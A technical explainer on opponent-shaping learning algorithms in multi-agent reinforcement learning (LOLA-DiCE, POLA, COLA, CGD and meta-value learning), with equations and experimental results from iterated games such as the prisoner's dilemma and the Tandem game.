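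LOLA-DiCE is built on the DiCE estimator. The agent plays a batch of simulated games, computes the opponent's next learning step from them, and keeps track of how that step depends on its own parameters, θ¹. It can repeat this for as many steps as memory allows. It then plays against the updated opponent and differentiates its own return through all of these steps. The original LOLA could look only one step ahead because it relied on a Taylor expansion.

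On the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate with batches of 64 games, less than a sixtieth of the number in the original experiments. The original LOLA did not learn stably with batches that small. This result rests on five runs. The new operator can't explain all of the improvement, because it estimates the same second derivative as before, and LOLA-DiCE also dropped the Taylor expansion. Second derivatives remained harder to estimate than gradients. With 100,000 samples, the estimated second derivatives had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.999 for the gradients.

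### Reducing the noise

A baseline is a typical return that a learner subtracts from the actual return to reduce noise. The original DiCE has one, but it corrects for each action separately, and each correction depends on only one player's parameters. The corrections therefore vanish from the derivative taken with respect to one player's parameters and then the other's, so the baseline does not reduce the noise in the shaping term.

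Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, rewrote the objective so that it uses advantages in place of rewards:

$$J=\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\square(a_{\le t})-\square(a_{<t})\big)A_t .$$

The difference between the two boxes is zero, but its derivatives contain the scores the estimate needs. Given an exact critic, this version needed far fewer samples on small random decision problems than DiCE or an intermediate version with a better baseline. Errors in a learned critic bias the second derivative as well as the first.

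*Storchastic* (2021) is a framework for differentiating calculations that involve random choices. It gives an example in which an earlier baseline fails to reduce the noise from the product of two scores, because neither random choice directly influences the other. The same problem arises when two players move simultaneously. *Storchastic* includes a baseline that covers this product.

Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a discount λ, between 0 and 1, that reduces the weight of past actions in the second derivative. Setting λ = 1 keeps all past actions at full weight, while setting λ = 0 keeps only the current action and makes the estimate less noisy but biased. In two tasks where a simulated robot had to adapt its movements, the estimate was too noisy at λ = 1, and in one of them learning was fastest with a low value above zero.

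Lowering λ to reduce variance is risky for opponent shaping, because reciprocity links an opponent's earlier move to the agent's later reply. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, the mixed second derivative comes entirely from such links. With λ = 0, the estimate multiplies only the scores of actions from the same round. These products average to zero, so the estimate has lower variance but no shaping term.

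### Information

LOLA's update uses the opponent's parameters, objective and learning rate. LOLA-DiCE also needs a simulator, because the agent has to play games against the opponent as it would be after a learning step.

An agent can replace some of this information with samples. In the opponent-modelling experiments in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the agent plays 400,000 games (200 batches of 2,000) between successive sets of policy updates. It also uses the opponent's rewards to train a critic for the opponent.

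The opponent's learning rate is different, because experimenters usually choose the look-ahead rate by trial and error. In the LOLA-DiCE experiments, the look-ahead rate was 1 and the agents' own learning rate was 0.3. The imagined opponent also took plain gradient steps, while the real agents used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The prediction therefore used the wrong learning rate and the wrong update rule, but the agents still learned to cooperate. This suggests that LOLA can work in simple games even when some of its information about the opponent is wrong. Searching for a look-ahead rate that works still adds to the computation needed for training.

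### Depth of reasoning

An agent that imagines five learning steps of a naive learner has to store more than one that imagines a single step, but its depth of belief is still one. Each extra level of belief raises the order of the highest derivative by one and multiplies the computation by a constant factor, while the noise in sampled estimates grows with the length of the game. Second-order LOLA's results in the prisoner's dilemma did not justify the extra depth.

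### POLA: a better-behaved update that costs more

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* introduced proximal LOLA (POLA) to stop LOLA's update from depending on how a policy is parameterised. Even an ordinary gradient step has this dependence. Suppose one agent stores its log-odds of cooperating as x, and another stores the same policy as u, with x = 2u. The second agent's gradient is twice as large, and each unit of u changes the log-odds by 2, so a step with the same learning rate changes its log-odds four times as much. With several parameters, reparameterising the policy can change the direction of learning as well as the speed.

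POLA therefore limits how far each update changes the policy's behaviour, instead of how far it changes the parameters. In terms of returns, the ideal update is

$$\theta^1_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \Big[V^1\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)-\beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_{\theta^1}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta})\Big],$$

$$\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\max_{\phi}\ \Big[V^2(\theta,\phi)-\beta_{\text{in}}\,D(\pi_{\theta^2}\,\|\,\pi_{\phi})\Big].$$

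D measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones, and the two β values set the strength of the penalties on that difference. The second line is the opponent's imagined response to the agent's new parameters θ, and in the first line the agent chooses θ taking that response into account. Both formulas depend only on how the policies behave, so two agents that behave identically make identical updates, provided each problem has a single solution. LOLA is the special case that replaces both returns with linear approximations and penalises changes in the parameters rather than in the action probabilities.

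The paper tested this on the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory and exact returns. It used three ways of storing the policy: a table with one number per state, a neural network, and a table with mixed parameters. In the mixed table, raising one parameter makes cooperation more likely in one state but reduces the log-odds of cooperating in the other four by twice as much. It can still represent every policy. These are the average probabilities of cooperation after training, over 20 runs and both agents, with the agent's own previous move first:

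| Method and policy | First move | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, mixed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| POLA, mixed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

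LOLA found tit-for-tat with the ordinary table. With the mixed table, it learned to cooperate only after it had cooperated and the opponent had defected, which is the opposite of reciprocity. POLA learned to reciprocate with both tables and, less strictly, with a neural network. With the network, it cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation and 45% of the time after the opponent exploited it. That gap of 0.54 is barely above the 0.52 needed to make cooperation worthwhile under the simple rule in the first section. LOLA had trouble with neural networks, but it learned to reciprocate with them when the payoffs favored cooperation more.

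POLA's two optimisation problems usually cannot be solved exactly, so the practical version, POLA-DiCE, approximates them with two loops. In the inner loop, the imagined opponent takes a few gradient steps towards its best response. In the outer loop, the agent takes one step on its own objective by differentiating through the opponent's steps, then resets the opponent and starts again. The main experiments used 2 inner steps and 200 outer steps for each update.

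Each outer step uses three batches of games, one for each of the two inner steps and one for the agent's own step. With 2,000 games per batch, one POLA update requires 1.2 million simulated games, compared with 4,000 for a LOLA-DiCE update with one imagined step. POLA uses only 1.5 times as many games per step of the agent's policy, because each POLA update contains 200 such steps and each LOLA-DiCE update contains one. Inner steps add to memory use, while outer steps mainly add to running time because the agent can discard its records after each outer step.

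The extra work produced more reliable cooperation. The paper tested both methods on a prisoner's dilemma in which recurrent neural networks could remember the whole game. Over 10 runs, LOLA-DiCE agents often learned to defect all the time, while POLA-DiCE agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that never cooperated. In the Coin Game, POLA-DiCE agents came close to the maximum cooperative score and also defended themselves against an opponent that took every coin. Trying seven other look-ahead rates did not improve LOLA-DiCE's results in either game. Both methods used Loaded DiCE and batches of 2,000 games, compared with the batches of 64 that had worked for five-number policies.

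POLA also works better than LOLA with a model of the opponent, since any model that predicts the same behaviour should lead to the same update. In the longer prisoner's dilemma, agents with fitted models did about as well as agents that could read each other's parameters. They did slightly worse in the Coin Game, even with four inner steps instead of two. LOLA's problem with opponent models is less general than its problem with the agent's own policy. When the agent's own policy was a simple table, LOLA learned to reciprocate if it modelled the opponent with a neural network, but not if it used a mixed table.

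POLA's experiments with one round of memory mostly took minutes on CPUs. A run of the longer prisoner's dilemma took 8 to 10 hours on one GPU, and a run of the Coin Game took about 24, although Aghajohari and colleagues later reported a POLA training time of 8 hours on a newer chip. Reusing the same games for several outer steps to save time made the agents learn to cooperate much less consistently.

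POLA's practical version only approximates the ideal update, so it still depends somewhat on how the policy is parameterized. Like SOS, POLA also keeps LOLA's mistaken assumption that the opponent does no shaping of its own.

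## COLA: learning updates that agree with each other

When two LOLA agents learn together, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. A natural fix is to give each agent a correct forecast of the other's step, but that forecast has to account for the other agent forecasting too. Willi and colleagues defined what it would mean for both agents' forecasts to be correct, and proposed Consistent LOLA (COLA) as a way to achieve this. They also tested an explanation for LOLA's trouble in the Tandem game. Letcher had suggested in a 2018 master's thesis that LOLA agents overshoot the stable fixed points because of their false assumption about the opponent. If so, agents with a correct assumption should not overshoot.

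### Higher-order LOLA

One way to correct the forecast is to raise the depth of belief one level at a time. Let h₀ be the naive step. At each further level, a player takes the gradient of its return on the assumption that the other player uses the update from the level below:

$$h^1_{n+1}=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+h^2_n),\qquad h^2_{n+1}=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1+h^1_n,\ \theta^2).$$

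Each h depends on both players' parameters, so the first player's gradient includes the effect of θ¹ on the second player's step. The look-ahead rate and the agents' own learning rate are both η, as in Willi and colleagues' experiments. Level one is exact LOLA, and level two is exact second-order LOLA. If the updates converge as n grows, their limit is infinite-order LOLA.

Foerster and colleagues stopped at level two, which brought no benefit in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether the sequence settles at all depends on the look-ahead rate, and the Tandem game shows how. The two players' updates are identical there and depend only on the sum of their forces, s = x + y. At a look-ahead rate of 1, Willi and colleagues proved that the update at level n is

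$$h_n=2^{\,n+2}-2(1+s).$$

At s = 1, where naive learners stop, the updates for levels zero to four are 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60. The term −2s causes this escalation. Each player expects that if it pushes one unit harder, the other will push two units less, so the total will fall by one. Wasted effort grows with the square of the total, so the harder a player expects the other to push, the more it can gain by pushing harder itself, and each level of belief roughly doubles the push.

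At a rate of 0.5, the sequence fails in another way, by alternating forever between two updates. A LOLA agent predicts that its naive opponent will bring the sum to exactly 1 whatever the agent does, so its own update is +1. A level-two agent predicts that constant update of +1, and its own update is −s. A level-three agent predicts −s, which would bring the sum to 0 whatever the agent does, so its update is +1 again.

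At a rate of 0.1 the sequence does converge:

| Level | Update of each player | Resting value of s | Summed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.200 − 0.200s | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (exact LOLA) | 0.168 − 0.128s | 1.313 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.171 − 0.152s | 1.122 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.171 − 0.144s | 1.190 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.171 − 0.147s | 1.164 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 0.171 − 0.146s | 1.171 | 0.40 |

Each extra level cuts the remaining error in the slope to about a third and reverses its sign, so the resting point swings from side to side. The error shrinks more slowly at higher rates, and at rates of 0.375 and above the sequence no longer converges in the ordinary sense. Even when it does converge, approaching the limit this way takes a lot of computation, because level n needs derivatives of order n + 1.

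### The consistency equations

The limit matters because of a property it has, and an agent could aim for that property directly. Call the two players' update rules f¹ and f². Each takes both players' current parameters and gives a change in one player's parameters. The rules are consistent if, for every pair θ¹ and θ²,

$$f^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1\big(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+f^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)\big),$$

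$$f^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big(\theta^1+f^1(\theta^1,\theta^2),\ \theta^2\big).$$

The right-hand side of the first equation is the step a shaping agent takes if it believes its opponent uses f². The left-hand side is the step the opponent believes the agent will take. When both equations hold, each agent's belief about the other's step is correct.

Naive learning fails this test because neither player accounts for the other's step, and LOLA fails because each player assumes the other learns naively. Infinite-order LOLA passes if both the updates and their derivatives converge as the order increases. The recursion computes each level's update from the previous one, so the limit of the updates should be an update that the recursion leaves unchanged, as the equations require. The derivatives must converge too because the recursion differentiates the opponent's update.

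### Competitive Gradient Descent

A formula for the limit would make the recursion unnecessary, and for a few years the literature seemed to contain one. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, proposed a learning rule, CGD, in which the players' steps are the Nash equilibrium of a simplified local game. In that game, each player's return depends on its own gradient, on the interaction between the two steps, and on a penalty for large steps. If u¹ and u² are the steps, the equilibrium satisfies

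$$u^1=\eta\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)\,u^2\big),\qquad u^2=\eta\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2+(\nabla_{\theta^2}\nabla_{\theta^1}V^2)\,u^1\big).$$

These equations are linear, so a computer can solve them for both steps at once. It can also start with both steps at zero and substitute repeatedly. The first substitution gives the naive step, the second gives the best reply to a naive step, and so on. Schäfer and Anandkumar described this expansion in terms of what each player thinks the other thinks, and wrote that it "would recover high order LOLA", which would have made CGD equal to infinite-order LOLA.

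Willi and colleagues proved that it does not. When the first player chooses u¹, it treats u² as fixed, ignoring how its own parameters affect u². The second substitution therefore gives LookAhead, which anticipates the opponent's step without trying to change it, and further substitutions give higher-order LookAhead. None of these updates contains the shaping term. Some later works follow this correction, including *ApproxED* (2023), which identifies the first-order expansion with LookAhead when describing an extension of CGD to more than two players.

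The mistake is easy to understand, because Schäfer and Anandkumar compared the update rules in zero-sum games, where V² = −V¹ and the shaping term therefore equals the look-ahead term. LOLA as published in 2017 keeps only the shaping term and LookAhead keeps only the look-ahead term, so with equal learning rates they make the same update. Their updates differ once the players have some interests in common.

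CGD's behaviour fits this account. In the Tandem game, each player's step is −2η(s − 1)/(1 + 2η), which is zero at s = 1. The stable fixed points are therefore also fixed points of CGD, and it converges to them for any η. In the prisoner's dilemma, both CGD agents end up defecting, even at a high look-ahead rate.

### How COLA learns an update rule

Without a formula, COLA searches for functions that satisfy the consistency equations. It represents f¹ and f² as two neural networks. Each network takes both players' parameters as input and outputs a proposed change to one player's parameters. Training repeats the following steps:

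1. Draw values for θ¹ and θ² at random from a chosen region.
2. Compute both networks' proposed updates.
3. Put them into the right-hand sides of the consistency equations.
4. Adjust the networks' weights to reduce the gap between the two sides.

The size of the gap is the consistency loss. If it is zero everywhere, each network's output is the correct shaping step against the other network. The agents start to learn the game only after this training, by repeatedly adding the networks' outputs to their policy parameters.

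For the Tandem game, Willi and colleagues drew each parameter from the range −1 to 1 and used networks with one layer of 8 units. For games where the parameters are log-odds, they drew values from −7 to 7 (probabilities from about 0.1% to 99.9%) and used three layers of 16 units.

COLA needs second derivatives, so it is not a first-order method. The right-hand side of each equation contains a gradient of the return, and COLA has to differentiate that gradient again to train the networks. It never needs derivatives above the second order, whereas infinite-order LOLA would need derivatives of every order. The networks replace the computations at the higher levels, and once they are trained, a policy update requires only running them forwards.

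Training worked very well in the Tandem game. The table gives average squared consistency losses over 1,000 random pairs of parameters.

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 12.35 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.66 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The original caption calls these values logarithms, but they fit the squared losses. At rate 1, for example, each player's LOLA update differs from its second-order update by 8, and 8² + 8² = 128. Higher orders reduce the loss at rates of 0.3 and below, barely change it at 0.5, where the updates alternate, and greatly increase it at 1. COLA's loss is close to zero at every rate.

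The prisoner's dilemma was harder. At a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA's loss was 1.06, against 381 for fourth-order LOLA. But at 0.03, COLA's loss was 0.16, while LOLA's was only 0.002 and fourth-order LOLA's was lower still. By this measure, LOLA at a low rate is much closer to consistency than COLA. When all the steps are small, it matters little which step an agent predicts for its opponent, and the errors of COLA's networks are larger than the error COLA was designed to remove.

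### Consistent agents still overshoot

The Tandem game is simple enough to solve the consistency equations by hand. Suppose both players use the same update, as + b. The first player then predicts a sum of (1 + a)s + b, and expects this to rise by 1 + a for each extra unit of its own force. Its consistency equation, written with the losses that the game defines, is

$$as+b=-\eta\Big(2(1+a)\big[(1+a)s+b\big]-2\Big).$$

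Both sides have to agree for every s, so

$$a=-2\eta(1+a)^2,\qquad b=2\eta\big(1-(1+a)b\big).$$

At η = 1 the first condition becomes 2a² + 5a + 2 = 0, which has two solutions:

| Update | Resting value of s | What happens nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − s/2 | 2 | Both players reach s = 2 in a single step |
| −2 − 2s | −1 | The distance from −1 triples at every step |

This proves that consistency does not determine a unique update rule, even in a quadratic game with linear updates. Willi and colleagues found two consistent linear solutions at every look-ahead rate. In practice, COLA gave similar results each time they trained it. Its runs at a look-ahead rate of 1 converged, so the networks must have learned something close to the first solution.

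Neither solution comes to rest at s = 1, where the game's stable fixed points lie, so consistent agents do not preserve them. The players' losses add up to 4 at s = 2 and at s = −1, compared with 0 at the stable fixed points. Willi and colleagues proved more generally that no linear consistent solution preserves more than one of the Tandem game's stable fixed points, at any look-ahead rate. Letcher had attributed LOLA's overshoot to its false assumption about the opponent, but these results show that the assumption can't be the whole cause.

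At a rate of 0.1, the stable solution is the limit in the earlier table. It rests at s = 1.171 with summed losses of 0.40, about half of exact LOLA's 0.82. The remaining overshoot is easier to understand after separating two beliefs that a player holds about its opponent. One is about what step the opponent will take now. LOLA players are wrong about this at their resting point, but at the consistent resting point each expects the other to stay put, and is right. The other belief is about how the opponent's step would change if the player pushed harder. A consistent player expects the opponent to ease off by 0.146 for each extra unit of force, so an extra unit seems to raise the sum by only 0.854. The player stops pushing when

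$$2\times0.854\times s=2,\qquad s=1.171.$$

The same thing can happen in any game. At a resting point the opponent's predicted step is zero, and the first consistency equation reduces to

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+(\nabla_{\theta^1}f^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1=0.$$

At a stable fixed point of the game, the first term is zero, but the second, like LOLA's shaping term, usually isn't. The second term therefore pushes the agent away from the fixed point, even when the forecast is accurate.

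A consistent player still reasons wrongly about timing. Letcher and colleagues had pointed out that LOLA treats the opponent's step as a response to the parameters the agent is about to choose, although the opponent can't see those until its next step. The consistency equations keep this assumption. In the Tandem game, each player pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, but the other computes its own step from the old parameters and expects the same. Willi and colleagues conclude that opponent shaping remains "arrogant" even with consistency, and call this a fundamental open problem.

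Like LOLA, COLA moves away from the stable fixed points and further from the sum of 0.5, at which the players do best together.

Another inconsistency concerns the agent's own learning. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) observe in *Meta-Value Learning* that LOLA and several of its descendants update only the opponent's parameters in the imagined step, and so assume that the agent's own parameters will stay fixed. COLA's equations do the same, since they evaluate the first player's return at its current parameters θ¹, although it is about to change them by f¹.

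### High look-ahead rates

Consistency brings a clearer benefit when agents take large steps. An example is the Hamiltonian game, the game from the first section in which one player wants xy low and the other wants it high. Willi and colleagues proved that LOLA, like Stable Opponent Shaping, diverges there at any look-ahead rate above 1. The game has exactly one linear solution to the consistency equations:

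$$f^1=-\frac{\eta\,(y+2\eta x)}{1+2\eta^2},\qquad f^2=-\frac{\eta\,(2\eta y-x)}{1+2\eta^2}.$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

$$\frac{1+\eta^2}{(1+2\eta^2)^2},$$

which is below 1 at every positive rate and falls as the rate rises. At a rate of 1 the factor is 2/9, and at 2 it is about 0.06. For LOLA with both terms, the factor at a rate of 2 is 53.

Single-round matching pennies gave a similar result. At a look-ahead rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower rates. Willi and colleagues also compared several orders of LOLA with COLA networks trained for 800 and 80,000 steps, and the more consistent update rules tended to produce less variable losses.

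The other two one-round games are harder to interpret. In the Ultimatum game, player 1 divides $10 either fairly, with $5 each, or unfairly, keeping $8 and offering $2. Player 2 always accepts a fair split but may reject an unfair one, in which case both get nothing. If player 1 offers the fair split with probability p, and player 2 accepts an unfair one with probability q, the expected returns are

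$$V^1=5p+8(1-p)q,\qquad V^2=5p+2(1-p)q .$$

Player 1 gains from being fairer only if q is below 5/8. But player 2 always gains in the short run by raising q, since $2 is better than nothing. To get the fair split, player 2 has to refuse unfair offers often enough to change what player 1 learns. Player 1 can strengthen player 2's reason to accept by making unfair offers more often.

At low look-ahead rates, every method in the comparison ended at the unfair split. At a high rate, only COLA reached the fair split reliably. Willi and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the fair split just moves $3 from player 1 to player 2, and the players share $10 either way. The result therefore isn't evidence that consistent agents find gains from cooperation that others miss.

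In Chicken, a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets +1, both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −100 if neither does. At high look-ahead rates, COLA agents swerved, while SOS agents and LOLA agents with the Taylor expansion crashed. The likely cause is the Taylor expansion, which replaces the return with a straight line, a poor approximation when a large step can turn a loss of 1 into a loss of 100. Consistency can't explain the difference, because exact LOLA agents also swerved, even though they make the same false assumption about each other as Taylor LOLA agents do. CGD agents swerved too, and they don't shape each other's learning at all. Chicken was the only game in the study where exact and Taylor LOLA behaved differently.

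### The prisoner's dilemma

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, all the methods learned to defect at a look-ahead rate of 0.03 because the rate was too low. At a rate of 1, COLA agents came close to the best possible total payoff, while agents using higher-order LOLA diverged.

The paper's introduction states that COLA, unlike LOLA, does not find tit-for-tat, but its results section reports a policy at the high rate that is "qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat", though noisier. Both can be true if COLA agents reciprocate loosely, cooperating less reliably after cooperation or forgiving some defections. Either way, COLA did not improve on the methods it was meant to correct. In the same paper, exact LOLA, Taylor LOLA and SOS all found tit-for-tat at a rate of 1, although each relies on a false assumption about the opponent.

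It is unclear why COLA's policy is noisier. A truly consistent update rule might lead to looser reciprocity, or the networks might not have been accurate enough, since their consistency loss in this game stayed around 1. A test with a much lower loss would help tell these explanations apart. The experiment does show that agents can learn to reciprocate without accurately predicting each other's updates. CGD's failure in the same game also suggests that the shaping term matters more here than accurate prediction.

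### Why COLA is hard to scale

COLA needs full access to the game, because its consistency equations include both players' return functions and its networks take both players' parameters as input. It could in principle use estimates of these, but errors in the estimates may do harm. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) cautions that detailed higher-order derivatives can make learning worse when an agent's model of the other player, or of how that player learns, is inaccurate.

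The forecast is also correct only if the opponent uses the matching update rule. COLA trains f¹ and f² together, so a COLA agent mispredicts a naive learner's update, just as a LOLA agent mispredicts another LOLA agent's. Two COLA agents trained separately could disagree too, because the equations can have several solutions. Repeated training runs give similar results in small games, which makes disagreement less likely there, but there is no guarantee for larger games. Willi and colleagues leave open whether a solution exists in every game.

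The most serious obstacle is the number of policy parameters. COLA's networks must output good updates throughout the region that training samples from. This region has two dimensions in the Tandem game, where training used 120,000 batches of 8 samples, and ten in the prisoner's dilemma. A grid with just three values for each parameter would have 9 points in the Tandem game and 59,049 in the prisoner's dilemma, because each added parameter triples the number. For two policies with a million parameters each, every COLA network would need two million inputs and a million outputs, and random samples would cover almost none of the region.

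Willi and colleagues tested COLA only on two-player games with at most five parameters per player, and left deep reinforcement learning and games with more players to future work. The closest successor, by Cooijmans and colleagues, also aims for consistency. They note that COLA's training method would also work for equations in which every player updates its policy, including the agent itself, but they chose to have the network learn a single number for each pair of policies, the meta-value, and to use its gradient as the update.

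## Meta-value learning: judging a policy by where learning will lead

Cooijmans and colleagues designed meta-value learning (MeVa) to be consistent, like COLA, but also to look more than one learning step ahead and to account for the agent's own learning. The meta-value estimates how well a player will do as learning continues from the current pair of policies.

### The meta-value

MeVa treats learning itself as a game, the meta-game. Its state is the joint policy x = (θ¹, θ²), a move is a change to one's own parameters, and the reward is the expected return with the current policies. The meta-value of a joint policy is the discounted sum of these returns as learning continues:

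$$W^1(x_0)=V^1(x_0)+\Gamma V^1(x_1)+\Gamma^2V^1(x_2)+\cdots$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are the joint policies after one and two learning steps. The meta-discount rate Γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. At Γ = 0.95, a return 14 steps away has about half the weight of the present one. (Cooijmans and colleagues write f for the return, V for the meta-value and γ for the meta-discount rate.)

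Everything after the first term adds up to Γ times the meta-value of x₁, which gives a Bellman equation, the standard relation between the value of a state and the value of the next one:

$$W^i(x)=V^i(x)+\Gamma\,W^i(x'),\qquad x'=\big(\theta^1+\eta\nabla_{\theta^1}W^1(x),\ \ \theta^2+\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}W^2(x)\big).$$

The equation is consistent because x' is the joint policy that the players reach if each follows the gradient of its own meta-value. Since x' includes both players' steps, the equation accounts for the agent's own learning as well as the opponent's. Unlike LOLA and COLA, it also gets the timing right, because it counts the return at x first and the opponent's response to x one step later.

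In the experiments, Cooijmans and colleagues multiply V by 1 − Γ, which turns the sum into a weighted average and keeps gradients at a similar scale whatever Γ is.

### Where LOLA's shaping term went

For small Γ, the meta-value is close to the return now plus a little of the return after one naive step by both players:

$$W^1(x)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+\Gamma\,V^1\big(\theta^1+\eta\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1,\ \theta^2+\eta\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big).$$

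Expanding the last term for small η and differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives

$$(1+\Gamma)\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\Gamma\eta\Big[\underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{shaping term}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{look-ahead term}}+\underbrace{2(\nabla^2_{\theta^1}V^1)\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1}_{\text{own learning}}\Big].$$

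The first two terms in the brackets are LOLA's. The last is new and moves the agent towards policies from which its own return will increase faster. The shaping term's weight relative to the naive gradient is ηΓ/(1 + Γ), so at Γ = 0.1 the agent shapes about as strongly as a LOLA agent with a look-ahead rate of η/11. At higher Γ, later steps also matter and this approximation no longer holds.

A MeVa agent never calculates any of these second derivatives. The cut-down prisoner's dilemma from the LOLA section shows how it can do without them. The opponent cooperates with probability c, and the agent cooperates with probability g after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. Start at c = 0.5, hold g fixed, and let the opponent learn naively at a rate of 0.5, so that c changes by 0.1 per step until it reaches 0 or 1:

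| g | Agent's return now | Where c goes | Weighted average return, Γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.20 | Falls to 0 | −1.89 |
| 0.6 | −1.30 | Rises to 1 | −0.70 |

The larger g lowers the agent's immediate return by 0.1 but raises its later returns by far more. The output of a network fitted to the last column therefore increases with g, although the immediate return decreases. LOLA gets the same information from the mixed second derivative, while MeVa gets it by observing where learning leads from different starting points. MeVa's policy update therefore needs only the first derivative of the network with respect to its inputs, which makes MeVa a first-order method. Unlike COLA, MeVa also needs no second derivatives of the game during training.

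The drawback is that Cooijmans and colleagues train the network to output accurate values but don't directly train its gradient, which the agent uses. An error of 0.01 sin(100θ) in the network's output barely affects the fit, but it can change the gradient by as much as 1.

### Training the network

The basic algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw random policies for both players.
2. Let them learn for a number of steps, with each MeVa agent following the gradient of the current network Ŵ. Any other kind of opponent follows its own learning rule.
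3. At each step, compute the temporal-difference error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$\delta_t=V^1(x_t)+\Gamma\,\hat W^1(x_{t+1})-\hat W^1(x_t).$$

4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared errors.

This is bootstrapping, meaning the network learns partly from its own predictions. The agent does not have to follow every trajectory to the end, but errors in one prediction can spread to others. To limit this, Cooijmans and colleagues compute the prediction for x_{t+1} with a copy of the network that changes more slowly, and use targets that combine the observed returns from several steps.

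MeVa is closely related to Q-learning, but an action in the meta-game is a change Δ to all of the agent's parameters, so there are far too many actions to compare their values one by one. Cooijmans and colleagues instead approximate the meta-value near x by a straight line and penalise long steps:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \ \Delta^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}W^1(x)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

The solution is Δ = η∇W¹, which is MeVa's update. The opponent's simultaneous step also affects the meta-value, but it doesn't change which Δ is best because it doesn't depend on Δ. The linear approximation is good only while every player takes small steps. The link to Q-learning also brings a known weakness, which is that nobody has proved that Q-learning converges in general when several agents with different interests each run it separately. Cooijmans and colleagues found that MeVa converged reliably in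 practice, and they conjecture that working at the level of policy updates simplifies the agents' interaction.

Early in training, the network's gradient is meaningless, and agents that follow it wander. A variant of MeVa therefore keeps the original game and learns only a correction to it. The network estimates U(x) = W(x'), the meta-value from the next step onwards, and the agent follows

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(x)+\Gamma\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\hat U^1(x).$$

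The naive gradient gives the agent a sensible direction even when the network is poor. In a large game, the agent would have to estimate that gradient from samples, as any naive learner does.

The agents also need to explore, since a network trained only on the trajectories it currently produces learns nothing about the rest. Adding random noise to each policy step produces a random walk that covers the space of policies badly. Cooijmans and colleagues instead flip the signs of some units in the network's last hidden layer, each with probability 1/16, and keep the flips for a whole trajectory. The agent then persistently seeks some features of the joint policy that it would normally avoid, so learning reaches unusual policies. From every tenth point on these trajectories, the agents follow the unaltered network for ten steps, and the network trains only on those steps.

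Cooijmans and colleagues tested these choices in the prisoner's dilemma by removing them one at a time, with 10 networks for each version. Replacing the sign flips with a simpler form of exploration made little difference. The version without the correction had trouble getting started. The network normally trains on many values of Γ, which it takes as an extra input. Training it only at Γ = 0.95 led to mutual defection. So MeVa's cooperation depends on training details that the Bellman equation does not specify.

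### Looking far enough ahead

Letcher's Logistic Game gives each player one parameter and has two stable fixed points. At A, both parameters are about −5 and each player's return is about −0.1. At B, both parameters are about 5 and each player's return is about 3.9. Both players prefer B, but each player's gradient points towards A as long as the other's parameter is clearly negative. If one player moves alone from A, its return drops to about −2 before its parameter passes zero and the other player's gradient reverses.

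Cooijmans and colleagues ran each method from a grid of starting points and recorded which runs ended with both parameters positive. Naive learners went to whichever fixed point was nearer. LOLA only slightly enlarged the region that leads to B, even with a bigger look-ahead rate. Second-order LOLA did better near the edges but was unstable around the origin, and third-order LOLA was worse. COLA helped both near the edges and around the origin, though it overshot B at high rates. MeVa agents reached B from every starting point on the grid once Γ exceeded 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly ten or more learning steps.

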